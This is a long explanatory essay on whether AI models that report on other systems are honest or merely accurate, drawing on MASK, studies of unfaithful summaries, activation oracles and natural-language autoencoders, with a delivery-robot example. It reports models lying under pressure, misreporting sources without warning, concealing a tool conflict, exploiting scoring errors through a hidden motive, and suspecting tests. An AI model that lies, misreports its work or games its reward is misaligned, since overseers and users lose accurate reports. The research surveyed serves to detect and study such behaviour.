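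Researchers could try to avoid these problems by giving a model a known belief, for instance by training it on invented documents that all repeat the same claim. But they would then have to check whether the model believed the claim. According to Smith and colleagues, experiments have found that this training sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible.

### The MASK benchmark

MASK, the test by Ren and colleagues that separates honesty from accuracy, also takes a practical view of belief. It defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when it is not under pressure to lie, provided its answers to related questions are consistent. Each test item concerns a statement known to be true or false, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The procedure has four parts.

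1. Ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms.
2. Check that the answers agree. For yes-or-no propositions, ask two further indirect questions. If the model doesn't know or its answers conflict, record that it has no belief.
3. In a separate conversation, give the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance by asking for a press statement on behalf of a client whom the truth would embarrass. Record its statement, or record that it evaded the question.
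4. Use another language model to work out which version of the proposition each answer supports, and compare the results. If the pressured statement contradicts the belief, the model lied. If the belief contradicts the known facts, the model was inaccurate.

Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result in 86.4 per cent of them. They tested 30 models on 1,500 items. Among ten well-known models from 2024 and early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6 per cent of items for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. No model was explicitly honest more than 46 per cent of the time, because models also evaded questions or had no consistent belief. Among 27 models compared, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Telling models to always be honest improved honesty by about 12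 per cent.

Later results are mixed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, quotes a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent from xAI's documentation for Grok Code Fast 1, well above the company's own limit of 50 per cent. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) claims that training for honesty reduced the rate at which that model lied. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, an independent researcher's preview without figures, describes runs on seven newer models. Most fitted the old pattern, but two were far more honest than their computing power would predict and were at or near the top for accuracy. This suggests that a model can become more capable without becoming less honest, though the preview does not name the two models.

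Some of the lies that MASK counts may be role play. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the system prompts in MASK looked like ones they would meet in real use, and the larger, newer models mostly found them unconvincing. When asked what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed AI safety researcher. The models may not have had these doubts before anyone asked. Anthropic, which has used the MASK scenarios in its own research, counts it as a fault if a model contradicts its neutral answer under pressure and then insists on the new one, whether or not the model is lying. This standard is reasonable for a developer who wants to remove the behaviour, but a resident can't use it to judge whether the narrator was insincere.

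Items on which the model has no belief also count as honest, because the score is one minus the share of lies. A narrator with no settled view of the planner could therefore get a perfect honesty score while giving every resident a different reason for Route B.

### Questioning the robot's narrator

To adapt MASK to the delivery robot, a tester could use a proposition about whether the planner chose Route B mainly because of battery use or pedestrian risk. The tester would first ask the narrator for the planner's reason in several separate conversations, so that it couldn't repeat an earlier answer. The tester would then ask indirect questions about what the planner would do if conditions changed.

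| Change | What the planner would do | Prediction if the narrator believes "battery" | Prediction if the narrator believes "pedestrians" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes are empty of people | Route B | Route B | Route A |
| Both routes use the same small amount of battery | Route A | Route A | Route B |
| Route B becomes busier than Route A | Route B | Route B | Route A |

In the last case, the pedestrian cost of Route B rises from 1 to 5. Finally, the tester would ask the narrator to explain the choice in a company leaflet about street safety. If the narrator had said "battery" and predicted accordingly, but wrote "pedestrians" in the leaflet, MASK would classify the leaflet as a lie. The tester would also have to rule out that the narrator had thought the leaflet was meant to be fiction.

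The neutral questions are necessary even if the narrator is given the planner's cost table. In 274 of the 1,000 public MASK items, the prompt supplies the relevant fact and the benchmark assumes that the model believes it. That assumption would be risky here because the narrator has to work out from the table that only removing the battery cost would change the decision. It may read all nine numbers correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

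Giving the same answer repeatedly is also weak evidence of a settled belief. A narrator that has only a map may say "pedestrians" every time because the same map prompts the same guess. Its predictions are stronger evidence. If they also match the last column of the table, the belief about pedestrians explains a pattern of answers, and on the pragmatic test the narrator has that belief. It can have the belief even if it had never considered the question before. A person asked for the first time why a neighbour moved house may form a view on the spot and still believe it.

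An answer that the narrator merely invented would have less effect on its other answers. The narrator might say "pedestrians" when asked why the robot took Route B, and then predict different routes for empty streets depending on how the tester worded the question. A tester could also suggest a reason that can't be right, such as saving time, since Route B is slower. If the narrator agrees with that as readily as with the other suggestions, we have little reason to think it believes any of them. A narrator with a settled belief should keep its answer when asked only "Are you sure?", but change it when the tester shows that the planner still chooses Route B without the pedestrian cost.

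### Summaries that depart from their source

A model can also misreport something that it seems able to report accurately. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this in summaries of texts in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. Their results concern documents, not planners, but a summariser, like the narrator, has to convey what something else contains, whatever its own assessment of the contents.

They wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair had the same structure and style, but one made a claim that models generally accept and the other made a conflicting claim. A typical document presented its claim as the finding of a large study by several institutions. The researchers called a summary faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate and open disclaimer. This is a different sense of "faithful" from the one that applies to explanations of a decision.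 They then measured the gap for each model:

FaithGap = share of faithful summaries of agreeable documents − share of faithful summaries of disagreeable documents

All the models did very well on the agreeable documents, so a general weakness at summarising does not explain the gap between the two shares, which ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with faithful summaries of 99 per cent of agreeable documents and 66.7 per cent of disagreeable ones. There was almost no gap on moral, political and scientific questions where the models had no confident view. Some models refused to write a summary, which a reader would notice, while others wrote one that stated the opposite of the source with no warning.

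The researchers also asked models to reason in writing before summarising, and compared the reasoning with the summary. Claude Sonnet most often argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, and then did not report the claim in its summary. When GPT-4o failed, it usually discussed structure and style in its reasoning, and never mentioned that it was changing the claim. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned and reported faithfully in 81.3 per cent of cases. The classification also includes cases where a model says in its reasoning that it will summarise faithfully and then does not.

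Zahraei and colleagues give further evidence that the models had not simply misread the documents. In one Gemma model, they found a component of its internal activity that differed between agreeable and disagreeable versions of the same document. When they removed it, 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful. The model could evidently produce a faithful summary, but something else in its processing prevented it. Instructing models to be faithful was less dependable, since it helped most of them but made five out of fifteen worse.

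The study gives stronger evidence that the models could report the documents accurately than that they misreported them insincerely. A model that first writes that a document claims something false, and then writes a summary with the opposite claim, seems to contradict what it believes about the document. But some of the reasoning treated the documents as satire or fiction, and a model that came to believe this may have misreported them sincerely. GPT-4o did not mention its changes, which could have been deliberate, habitual, or based on a view of the document that never appeared in its written reasoning. The effect was also milder on 328 real social media posts with false health claims. Models still misreported between 37 and 46 per cent of them when asked directly, but they mostly weakened the claims and almost never reversed them.

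The study did not test a narrator on a planner's log, but a similar failure is easy to imagine. If the log showed that the planner gave pedestrians very little weight, a narrator trained to avoid callous statements might describe the planner as more considerate than it was, even though it could easily have copied out the numbers.

### Three kinds of false report

The narrator's sentence about pedestrians may therefore be false for any of three reasons. It may express a false belief, as when the narrator consistently infers from the map that pedestrians were decisive and predicts the robot's routes accordingly. It may contradict what the narrator believes, as when the narrator has worked out that battery was decisive but writes "pedestrians" in the leaflet. Or the narrator may have no belief about the matter, as when it would have agreed just as readily that the robot was saving time.

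Only the first of these is a sincere mistake. The third is easy to confuse with it, because the narrator isn't withholding a better answer in either case. But someone can correct a narrator's false belief about the planner, whereas a narrator with no belief may accept a correction in one conversation and then give the next resident another invented reason.

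## How accurately language models report on other systems: the experiments

Experiments have measured how often a language model is right about another system when given different levels of access to it. Most had one language model report on the activations of another, and one had a language model explain agents in simulated worlds. None used an arrangement quite like the delivery robot's.

### A narrator that sees only behaviour

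Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, built a system that explains an agent's actions using only the situations the agent was in and what it did there. They train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to imitate the agent. To explain an action, they follow the tree's questions down to that action and turn the path into text. A language model then writes an explanation from the path, a description of the environment and a few examples.

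The researchers tested this on simulated search-and-rescue teams, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They had programmed the agents' strategies, so they knew the real reason for each move. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, while others explored all the rooms first. Both strategies sometimes lead to the same move. A human expert checked whether GPT-4's explanations of those moves named the strategy the agent was following.

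| What GPT-4 received | Right about agents that rescue first | Right about agents that explore first |
|---|---|---|
| The decision path | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of the agent's behaviour | 60% | 0% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% |

Each figure is based on only 20 explanations, but the zeros are striking. GPT-4 assumed that an agent in a rescue task would hurry to rescue people, even when given examples of the agent doing something else. The robot's narrator makes a similar mistake when it gives a considerate reason for a route because the map shows a quiet street. Newer models may assume less than GPT-4, but no model could work out the strategy from a single move that fits both strategies. Even with the decision path, GPT-4 named the specific goal of the exploring agents in only 35 per cent of these cases.

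Giving GPT-4 the decision path also greatly reduced the number of facts it invented. Surprisingly, it sometimes invented more when it had examples of behaviour than when it had neither. Without either, it tended to be cautious, and its explanations contained fewer inventions but were also less accurate. A model that rarely invents facts may therefore just be making few specific claims.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times higher with an explanation based on the decision path than with none, and about 14 times higher than with an explanation based on examples of behaviour. This suggests that explanations based on examples were worse than no explanation. But people did not clearly prefer the better explanations. In interviews, some participants said that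 an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants were also unable to pick out the invented facts, as there was no significant relation between the statements they marked as false and those that were false.

People did about as well with the decision-path explanations as with a human expert's, which is impressive given how little access the narrator had. But the tree only copies what the agent does, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it may not show how the agent decides. If quiet roads always saved battery too, a tree could predict all the robot's routes from pedestrian data alone, even if the planner chose them to save battery. The narrator's explanation would then be accurate about the tree but wrong about the planner.

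### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle has much closer access. It is a language model that answers questions about activations from another model, the target. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed, the oracle and the target start from the same model. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation *v* from the target to the oracle's own activation *h*:

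*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* without changing its direction, so that activations from different places have a size the oracle can handle.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone it has to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In others, the oracle has to give the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

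The researchers then tested oracles on information that wasn't in the target's text. In one test, the target had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, the target followed hidden instructions, and the oracle identified them 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent. Oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of the four main tasks, so they can evidently read information that isn't in the target's text.

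The oracles also miss a lot. The researchers taught several models invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods, and then gave each model only a person's name. Oracles for the open models recovered about 14 per cent of the facts, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35 per cent. The open models themselves answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these people. The oracles may not account for the whole difference. The same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so the facts may not have been clearly present in the activations that the oracles received.

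A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and an oracle's accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that one oracle named the secret word 6 per cent of the time from activations halfway through the target and 41 per cent of the time from activations three-quarters of the way through. The paper also cites work by Jakkli and colleagues, who tried oracles on safety tasks and found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check. A vague or wrong answer from one layer therefore doesn't show that the target doesn't represent the information.

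### How sure the oracle is

An oracle that is often wrong could still be useful if it indicated when to doubt it. Karvonen and colleagues warn that theirs does not, because it was never trained to express uncertainty and will usually answer even when it has little evidence. Torrielli and colleagues looked for another way to tell when an oracle's answer should be doubted. They tested four oracles on the secret-word game, with 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method. The oracles were right on 17 to 65 per cent of the samples.

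The researchers learned nothing useful about any of the four oracles by asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. One oracle gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. In one pair of samples where the secret word was "blue", an oracle gave the right word in one and a wrong word in the other, and reported 100 per cent confidence both times.

Asking the same question 20 times worked much better. The researchers took the most common answer and treated its share of the 20 as the confidence. In the "blue" example, this gave 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one. The researchers had to adjust the oracle's randomness to make these shares match the actual rate of correct answers as closely as possible, but five secret words with known answers were enough to do this. When they knew all 20 possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked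 even better. This increased every oracle's accuracy, more than doubling it in one case, partly because the oracle could no longer give a generic word such as "secret" instead of the answer.

The robot's developers could use either method. They could have the narrator score "time", "battery" and "pedestrians" as possible reasons and report the highest-scoring one with its score. This works only if the true reason is on the list, since the method always picks something. They could instead question the narrator repeatedly, but a narrator misled by its map could give the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20. Torrielli and colleagues showed that agreement is a good guide to whether oracles are right on one task with known answers. The developers would have to check this again for a narrator, using planners whose reasons they already know.

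### Training a narrator by reconstruction

Oracles need training examples with known answers, but few exist for the most interesting questions about a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbaliser describes an activation in English, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description. If the reconstructor succeeds, the description must have carried a lot of information about the activation.

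If the two copies are simply connected, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The main training then repeats four steps.

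1. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes several descriptions of it.
2. The reconstructor reads each description, without seeing the activation, and produces its own version of the activation.
3. The training program measures the squared distance between the original and each reconstruction.
4. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce these distances, and makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions that led to the smallest ones.

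A further penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its earlier writing style. Without such precautions, its text could become a code that the reconstructor could decode but people couldn't read.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (mean squared distance from activation to reconstruction) / (mean squared distance from activation to the average activation)

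A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised stage, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true, but they have still led researchers to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model was persistently treating the user as a Russian speaker, so the researchers searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but whose responses had been left untranslated.

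In another case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. A separate method that traces influences inside the model supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

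Here too, what the verbaliser can report depends on the layer it reads. In another experiment, the target model had a hidden motive. Its developers had taught it to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. A verbaliser that read activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned these scoring errors in general terms. One that read a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not the idea that connected them.

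### Counting false claims

The descriptions also contain many confabulations. To measure them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract each description's claims about the text the target was reading and check them against that text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually still related to the passage. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

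The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though the reward should favour true ones. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and got a worse result. As reconstruction improved, false or unsupported claims and faults in the writing became more common. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. The two studies used different target models and judges, so their results don't strictly conflict, and neither found that confabulation falls with training.

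Lek and colleagues also examined four finished verbalisers that Anthropic had released. Between 76 and 93 per cent of their claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. The descriptions were still informative. A judge that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. It could also answer questions about features of the text, such as its topic and tense, with about 79 to 86 per cent accuracy.

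One example shows how a description can be both useful and false. The source text was about a performer called Jonn Hart and broke off just after giving his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbaliser wrote that his real name was Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but someone who read only the description would learn that the text had just revealed a person's real name, and roughly how the surname sounded. The reconstructor can use the same clues, and "his name is Gellell" helps it as much as the accurate "a name like Gellell" would.

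The usual reward has another defect, which Lek and colleagues demonstrate with a small example. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, always with length 1. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions and is clearly informative. But the reconstructor has to produce a single vector of length 1. For such a vector, the smallest average squared distance it can achieve is

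2 − 2‖*μ*‖

where *μ* is the average of the activations that the description leaves open. Left and right average to zero, and so do all four directions together. The best possible distance is therefore 2 with the description and 2 without it, and the verbaliser earns nothing for being informative.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description together with a version of the activation that random noise has partly obscured. If the noisy version could be either "right" or "up", the description "horizontal" is enough for the reconstructor to identify "right", so the verbaliser is rewarded. This method considerably reduced the share of false or unsupported claims, with little change in how useful the descriptions were on average.

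| Target model | Usual reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Even the best of these figures is very high for a narrator that has to inform the public. The new reward still favors whatever helps recover the activation, and Lek and colleagues point out that it may continue to reward unsupported wording.

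All these counts concern claims about the text the target was reading. The robot's resident wants to know the planner's reasons, which correspond to a verbaliser's claims about what the target is thinking or trying to do. Nobody can check those claims against a text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their results do not cover them. They advise using the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and confirming these by other methods.

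### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction could not test such claims even in principle, because the reconstructor can recover an activation from information that identifies it, without any information about what it does in the target.

They imagine a description in two parts: a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to pick out the activation. If so, the second adds nothing to the score, and the verbaliser could replace it with a false account of the state's purpose while losing little or no score. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score by moving the result closer to the original, which a false statement can also do.

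The narrator's sentence about the robot has the same two parts, a description of the choice and a reason for it. Suppose the planner were a neural network and a verbaliser described its state as "choosing the longer, quieter road, to keep away from pedestrians". The words "longer, quieter road" could identify the state so well that the reconstruction score would not show that the reason was wrong.

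Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Chalnev independently developed a similar system, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. But simple classifiers were better than the system at identifying the kind of activation. Chalnev took the 95.7 per cent figure mainly as evidence that the cycle of describing and reconstructing worked, not that the descriptions were good.

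Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that change the target's internal state and observe what it does. In one such experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had not contributed to the answer in the way they thought, the answer would probably have stayed the same or changed in some other way.

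Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran tests of this kind on some of their descriptions. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, in a prompt that also mentioned a reward for even ones. The model nearly always chose an even number without mentioning the reward, although the verbaliser's description did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between these activations to the model's activation, it chose odd numbers much more often. They regard this as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed about its situation.

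Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but say that it could have been a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output rather than a belief. Their doubt about the word "belief" is reasonable, but it matters less for explaining a decision. Someone who asks why the model chose an even number has a good answer once they know that information about the reward made the difference, whatever they call the state that carried it. The objection is stronger where nobody has run such an experiment, as is true of nearly all descriptions.

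Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it didn't say so. Descriptions that mentioned a test became less common when they made the prompts more realistic, and more common when they pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test". Šekrst and Geld reply that a state which merely registered artificial wording would have produced the same results. Their objection has force because the experiment leaves several explanations open.

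### Reading itself and reading another model

Oracles and verbalisers are built from the model they describe, which gives them an advantage over the robot's narrator. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Li and colleagues trained models to explain aspects of internal computation. A model explained its own computation better than a different model did, which Li and colleagues call privileged access.

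Something like introspection might explain the result, but so might the similarity between two copies of a model, which share an architecture and encode information in much the same way. Neither would help a narrator describe a planner of an entirely different design. Karvonen and colleagues also note that models can learn to interpret activations from a different model. Still, accuracy figures for a model that reads its own copy are probably higher than the robot's narrator would achieve.

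A verbaliser can also fall back on its prior knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that theirs could infer things the activation doesn't contain, and they noticed a particular danger when they trained verbalisers to answer questions. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, one verbaliser invented a theory about memorable brand names. The question had given it material for a made-up explanation. Residents will nearly always ask the narrator this kind of question, such as "Why did the robot take the longer road?"

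### When the action depends on the explanation

In all these designs, the narrator's words have no effect on what the target does. A developer could instead connect the two, so that the system first writes down a reason and then acts on it. This would change what it means for the explanation to be false.

Suppose the robot's planner received the narrator's sentence before choosing a route, and then compared the routes only on the cost named in the sentence. On the original day, Route A has a battery cost of 9 and a pedestrian cost of 2, while Route B has a battery cost of 3 and a pedestrian cost of 1. On a busy day, Route B's pedestrian cost is 5.

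| Sentence the planner receives | Choice on the original day | Choice on the busy day |
|---|---|---|
| "Save battery" | Route B | Route B |
| "Keep away from pedestrians" | Route B | Route A |

With this planner, "It took the longer road to keep away from pedestrians" would be true on the original day, because the narrator's sentence has now made pedestrians the reason. The same sentence was false about the original planner, even though it took the same road. The narrator can be accurate without information about the planner because it is setting the planner's goal rather than reporting on it.

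If the sentence were still false, the fault would be different. Suppose the narrator writes "keep away from pedestrians" on the busy day and the robot takes Route B anyway. The planner has failed to follow the sentence, as when a person announces a plan and then does something else. Engineers would have to repair the connection between the narrator and the planner. Giving the narrator better access to the planner's scores would not help, because the narrator has not misread the planner.

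The table also shows why it is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether the connection works. On the original day, the robot takes Route B whichever sentence the planner receives, so a planner that ignored the sentence would choose the same route. To test the connection, engineers have to find a case where the two sentences should lead to different routes, such as the busy day, and swap one sentence for the other.

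Language models that write out their reasoning before answering appear to base their answers on it, but the connection is often weak. Šekrst and Geld review experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the answer often stayed the same. In other experiments, a hint in the prompt swayed the answer, but the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Robots that put their reasoning into words before they move may also not act on it, which is why *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* calls for tests that intervene in the computation.

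Connecting action to explanation also doesn't show why the narrator wrote that sentence and not another. It may have named pedestrians because the street looked quiet, or because its developer wanted a considerate robot. In both cases, the sentence would be a true account of the planner's choice but would reveal nothing about the narrator's reason for writing it. Using the explanation as a rule can also lead to a worse route. On the busy day, "keep away from pedestrians" sends the robot along Route A, although Route B still has the lower total cost.

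Many chatbot users already rely on one model's report of another's reasoning, because some developers do not show the full reasoning that a model writes before it answers and instead offer a summary by a separate model. The summary may misreport the written reasoning, or it may accurately report reasoning that had little influence on the answer. Someone with access to the full reasoning could detect the first fault by comparing the two texts. Detecting the second requires experiments on the model that wrote the reasoning.

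### Accuracy and confidence are not sincerity

The experiments measure whether a narrator's claims are true, how much a reader can learn from them, and whether its confidence matches its success, but not whether it believes what it writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may report honestly even when the target would not, because its training rewards it for conveying everything in the activation. Here "honestly" can only mean "accurately", because the reward depends on the distance between two activations and would be the same whether or not the verbaliser believed its description.

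The results on confidence come closest to a test of sincerity. An oracle that claims 100 per cent confidence in an answer, but gives that answer only 10 per cent of the time, seems to claim more than it believes. It might even be insincere by Marsili's criterion, if the frequency of an answer reflects the oracle's degree of belief, but that frequency may reflect only how it chooses words. Torrielli and colleagues also found some useful signal in the probabilities the oracles gave to five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", when they had to choose between them. The oracles therefore had some information about their reliability that their written numbers did not express. Nobody had trained them to express it, so a lack of skill explains this at least as well as insincerity does.

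To separate honesty from accuracy, researchers would have to give a narrator a test like MASK, with questions about a planner. The studies of oracles and verbalisers did not do this. Their narrators were under no pressure to please a client or protect a reputation, and their reports were still wrong much of the time.

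## Speaking without adequate grounds: negligence, overconfidence and indifference to truth

A narrator can believe their own false report without good reason. The traditional definition of lying doesn't take this into account, because it depends only on whether the speaker believes the statement. But a resident who learns that the narrator had seen only a map may feel that stating the planner's reason without qualification was dishonest, not just mistaken.

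### What "because" conveys

Suppose the narrator says of the delivery robot, "It turned because of pedestrians." The sentence is about the planner, but it also suggests that the narrator has some way of knowing how the planner decided.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", although both halves could be true. He thought this was because people who assert something imply that they know it, so the second half denies what the first implies. It would be just as absurd for a language model to say of another system, "It turned because of pedestrians, but I have no idea how it chooses." Peter Unger supported Moore's explanation by pointing out that "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to a flat statement, and that a speaker can't escape the question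 by replying that they never claimed to know. Speakers who fall back on "I think so" or "probably" have replaced their statement with a weaker one.

Some philosophers reply that speakers imply only that they have good reasons, since nobody who has just heard excellent reasons asks, "But how do you know?" The narrator fails even this standard, because a map showing a quiet road isn't a good reason to say that pedestrians were the deciding factor.

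A report of somebody's reasons also suggests that the reporter has access to them. The narrator could find out in many ways that it is raining, but the planner's reasons are inside the planner, and residents will assume that a program built to explain the planner can look there. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, describes a similar assumption about chatbots that explain their own answers. Such an explanation is only more output, from another run of the model, but people treat it as privileged information about the run that produced the answer. His example is a lawyer in New York who asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real. It replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. The case did not exist, and the mention of databases made the answer sound as if someone had checked it.

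Sarkar thinks such explanations can't reflect how the model produced its answer, because the model has no access to that information. This objection applies to a narrator that has only a map, but not to one that can read the planner's cost table. Sarkar proposes that a chatbot say it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer, labelled as such. That would suit the narrator with only a map, which could say, "I can't see how the planner chose, but the longer road is safer for pedestrians, which would be a reason to take it."

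*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) gives a way to check whether a narrator is entitled to more than this. It discusses models that account for human decisions, and asks whether a weaker system that knows only the choice and invents a reason for it would pass the same test. For the robot, a tester could keep the choice fixed and change the reason. Suppose Route A's battery cost falls from 9 to 3 and its pedestrian cost rises from 2 to 8. The totals are still 21 and 16, and the planner still takes Route B, but now only removing the pedestrian cost changes the decision, because Route A would then cost 13 and Route B 15. A narrator that reads the columns correctly will change its explanation from "battery" to "pedestrians". One that says "pedestrians" in both cases lacks adequate grounds for a causal explanation in either.

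### A false claim about one's own grounds

These points support an argument that a sincere report about the planner can still be insincere in another respect.

1. A narrator that flatly states the planner's reason conveys that it has adequate grounds for a claim about how the planner chose.
2. A narrator that has seen only the route and a map does not have adequate grounds for such a claim.
3. So its report carries a false claim about its own grounds, whatever it believes about the planner.
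4. If the narrator represents its lack of access, and understands that a map can't settle the matter, it does not believe this claim about its grounds.
5. So its report is insincere about its grounds, even if it is sincere about the planner.

Three versions of the robot case show how much depends on the narrator's access and on what it says about it.

| What happened | What it says about the planner | What it conveys about its access |
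|---|---|---|
| It saw the scores, misread them and said "pedestrians" | False, but believed | True |
| It saw only the route, said so, and offered "pedestrians" as a guess | A wrong guess, presented as a guess | True |
| It saw only the route, did not say so, and said "pedestrians" | False, but believed | False, and insincere if it represents its lack of access |

The narrator that misread the scores does not know the planner's reason, because its belief about that reason is false. If a flat statement implies that the speaker knows it to be true, the narrator also falsely implied that it knew the reason. But it thought it did, so it was sincere about both the planner and its own grounds.

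The narrator that did not say what access it had could be criticized even if it had correctly guessed "battery", because the resident would still have a false idea of how far to trust its next report.

One objection is that the narrator never said it had seen the scores. Honesty in the narrow sense covers only what a speaker states, and the narrator merely implied something false, as Mary did when she misled John about her ex-boyfriend with a true remark about his illness. A follow-up question largely removes this difficulty. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask a system about itself and about what it has left out, which they call truthfulness amplification. If a resident asks, "Did you see how the planner compared the routes?" and the narrator says "yes", it has now stated the falsehood.

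If the model says "no", it could evidently have qualified its first answer. That doesn't prove it was insincere at the time, since it may have worked out what it had seen only when asked. Evidence from its written reasoning or activations would be stronger. For example, the model might note in its reasoning that no scores were available, then hide this from the resident in its answer.

### How good the grounds must be

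The second premise of the argument relies on a standard for adequate grounds, and philosophers disagree about that standard. Under Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, one must assert something only if one knows it. He thinks this rule makes assertion what it is, much as the rules of chess make chess what it is, and he compares asserting without knowledge to giving an order without the authority to give it. One argument for the norm is that many people find it improper to say flatly, before a lottery is drawn, that a particular ticket will lose, although it almost certainly will. The norm explains this because the speaker doesn't know that the ticket will lose. By the same reasoning, a narrator couldn't justify a flat explanation just by saying that most detours are due to pedestrians.

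Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that people sometimes assert what they don't know without deserving criticism. She proposes that a speaker need not believe a statement, as long as it would be reasonable for them to believe it. In her best-known case, a teacher rejects evolution for religious reasons but recognises how strong the evidence is, and so teaches her pupils that humans evolved. Lackey finds nothing wrong with this. Her norm requires good grounds but not sincerity, so a narrator may give a well-supported report without believing it, but may not offer a guess from a map, even a sincere one.

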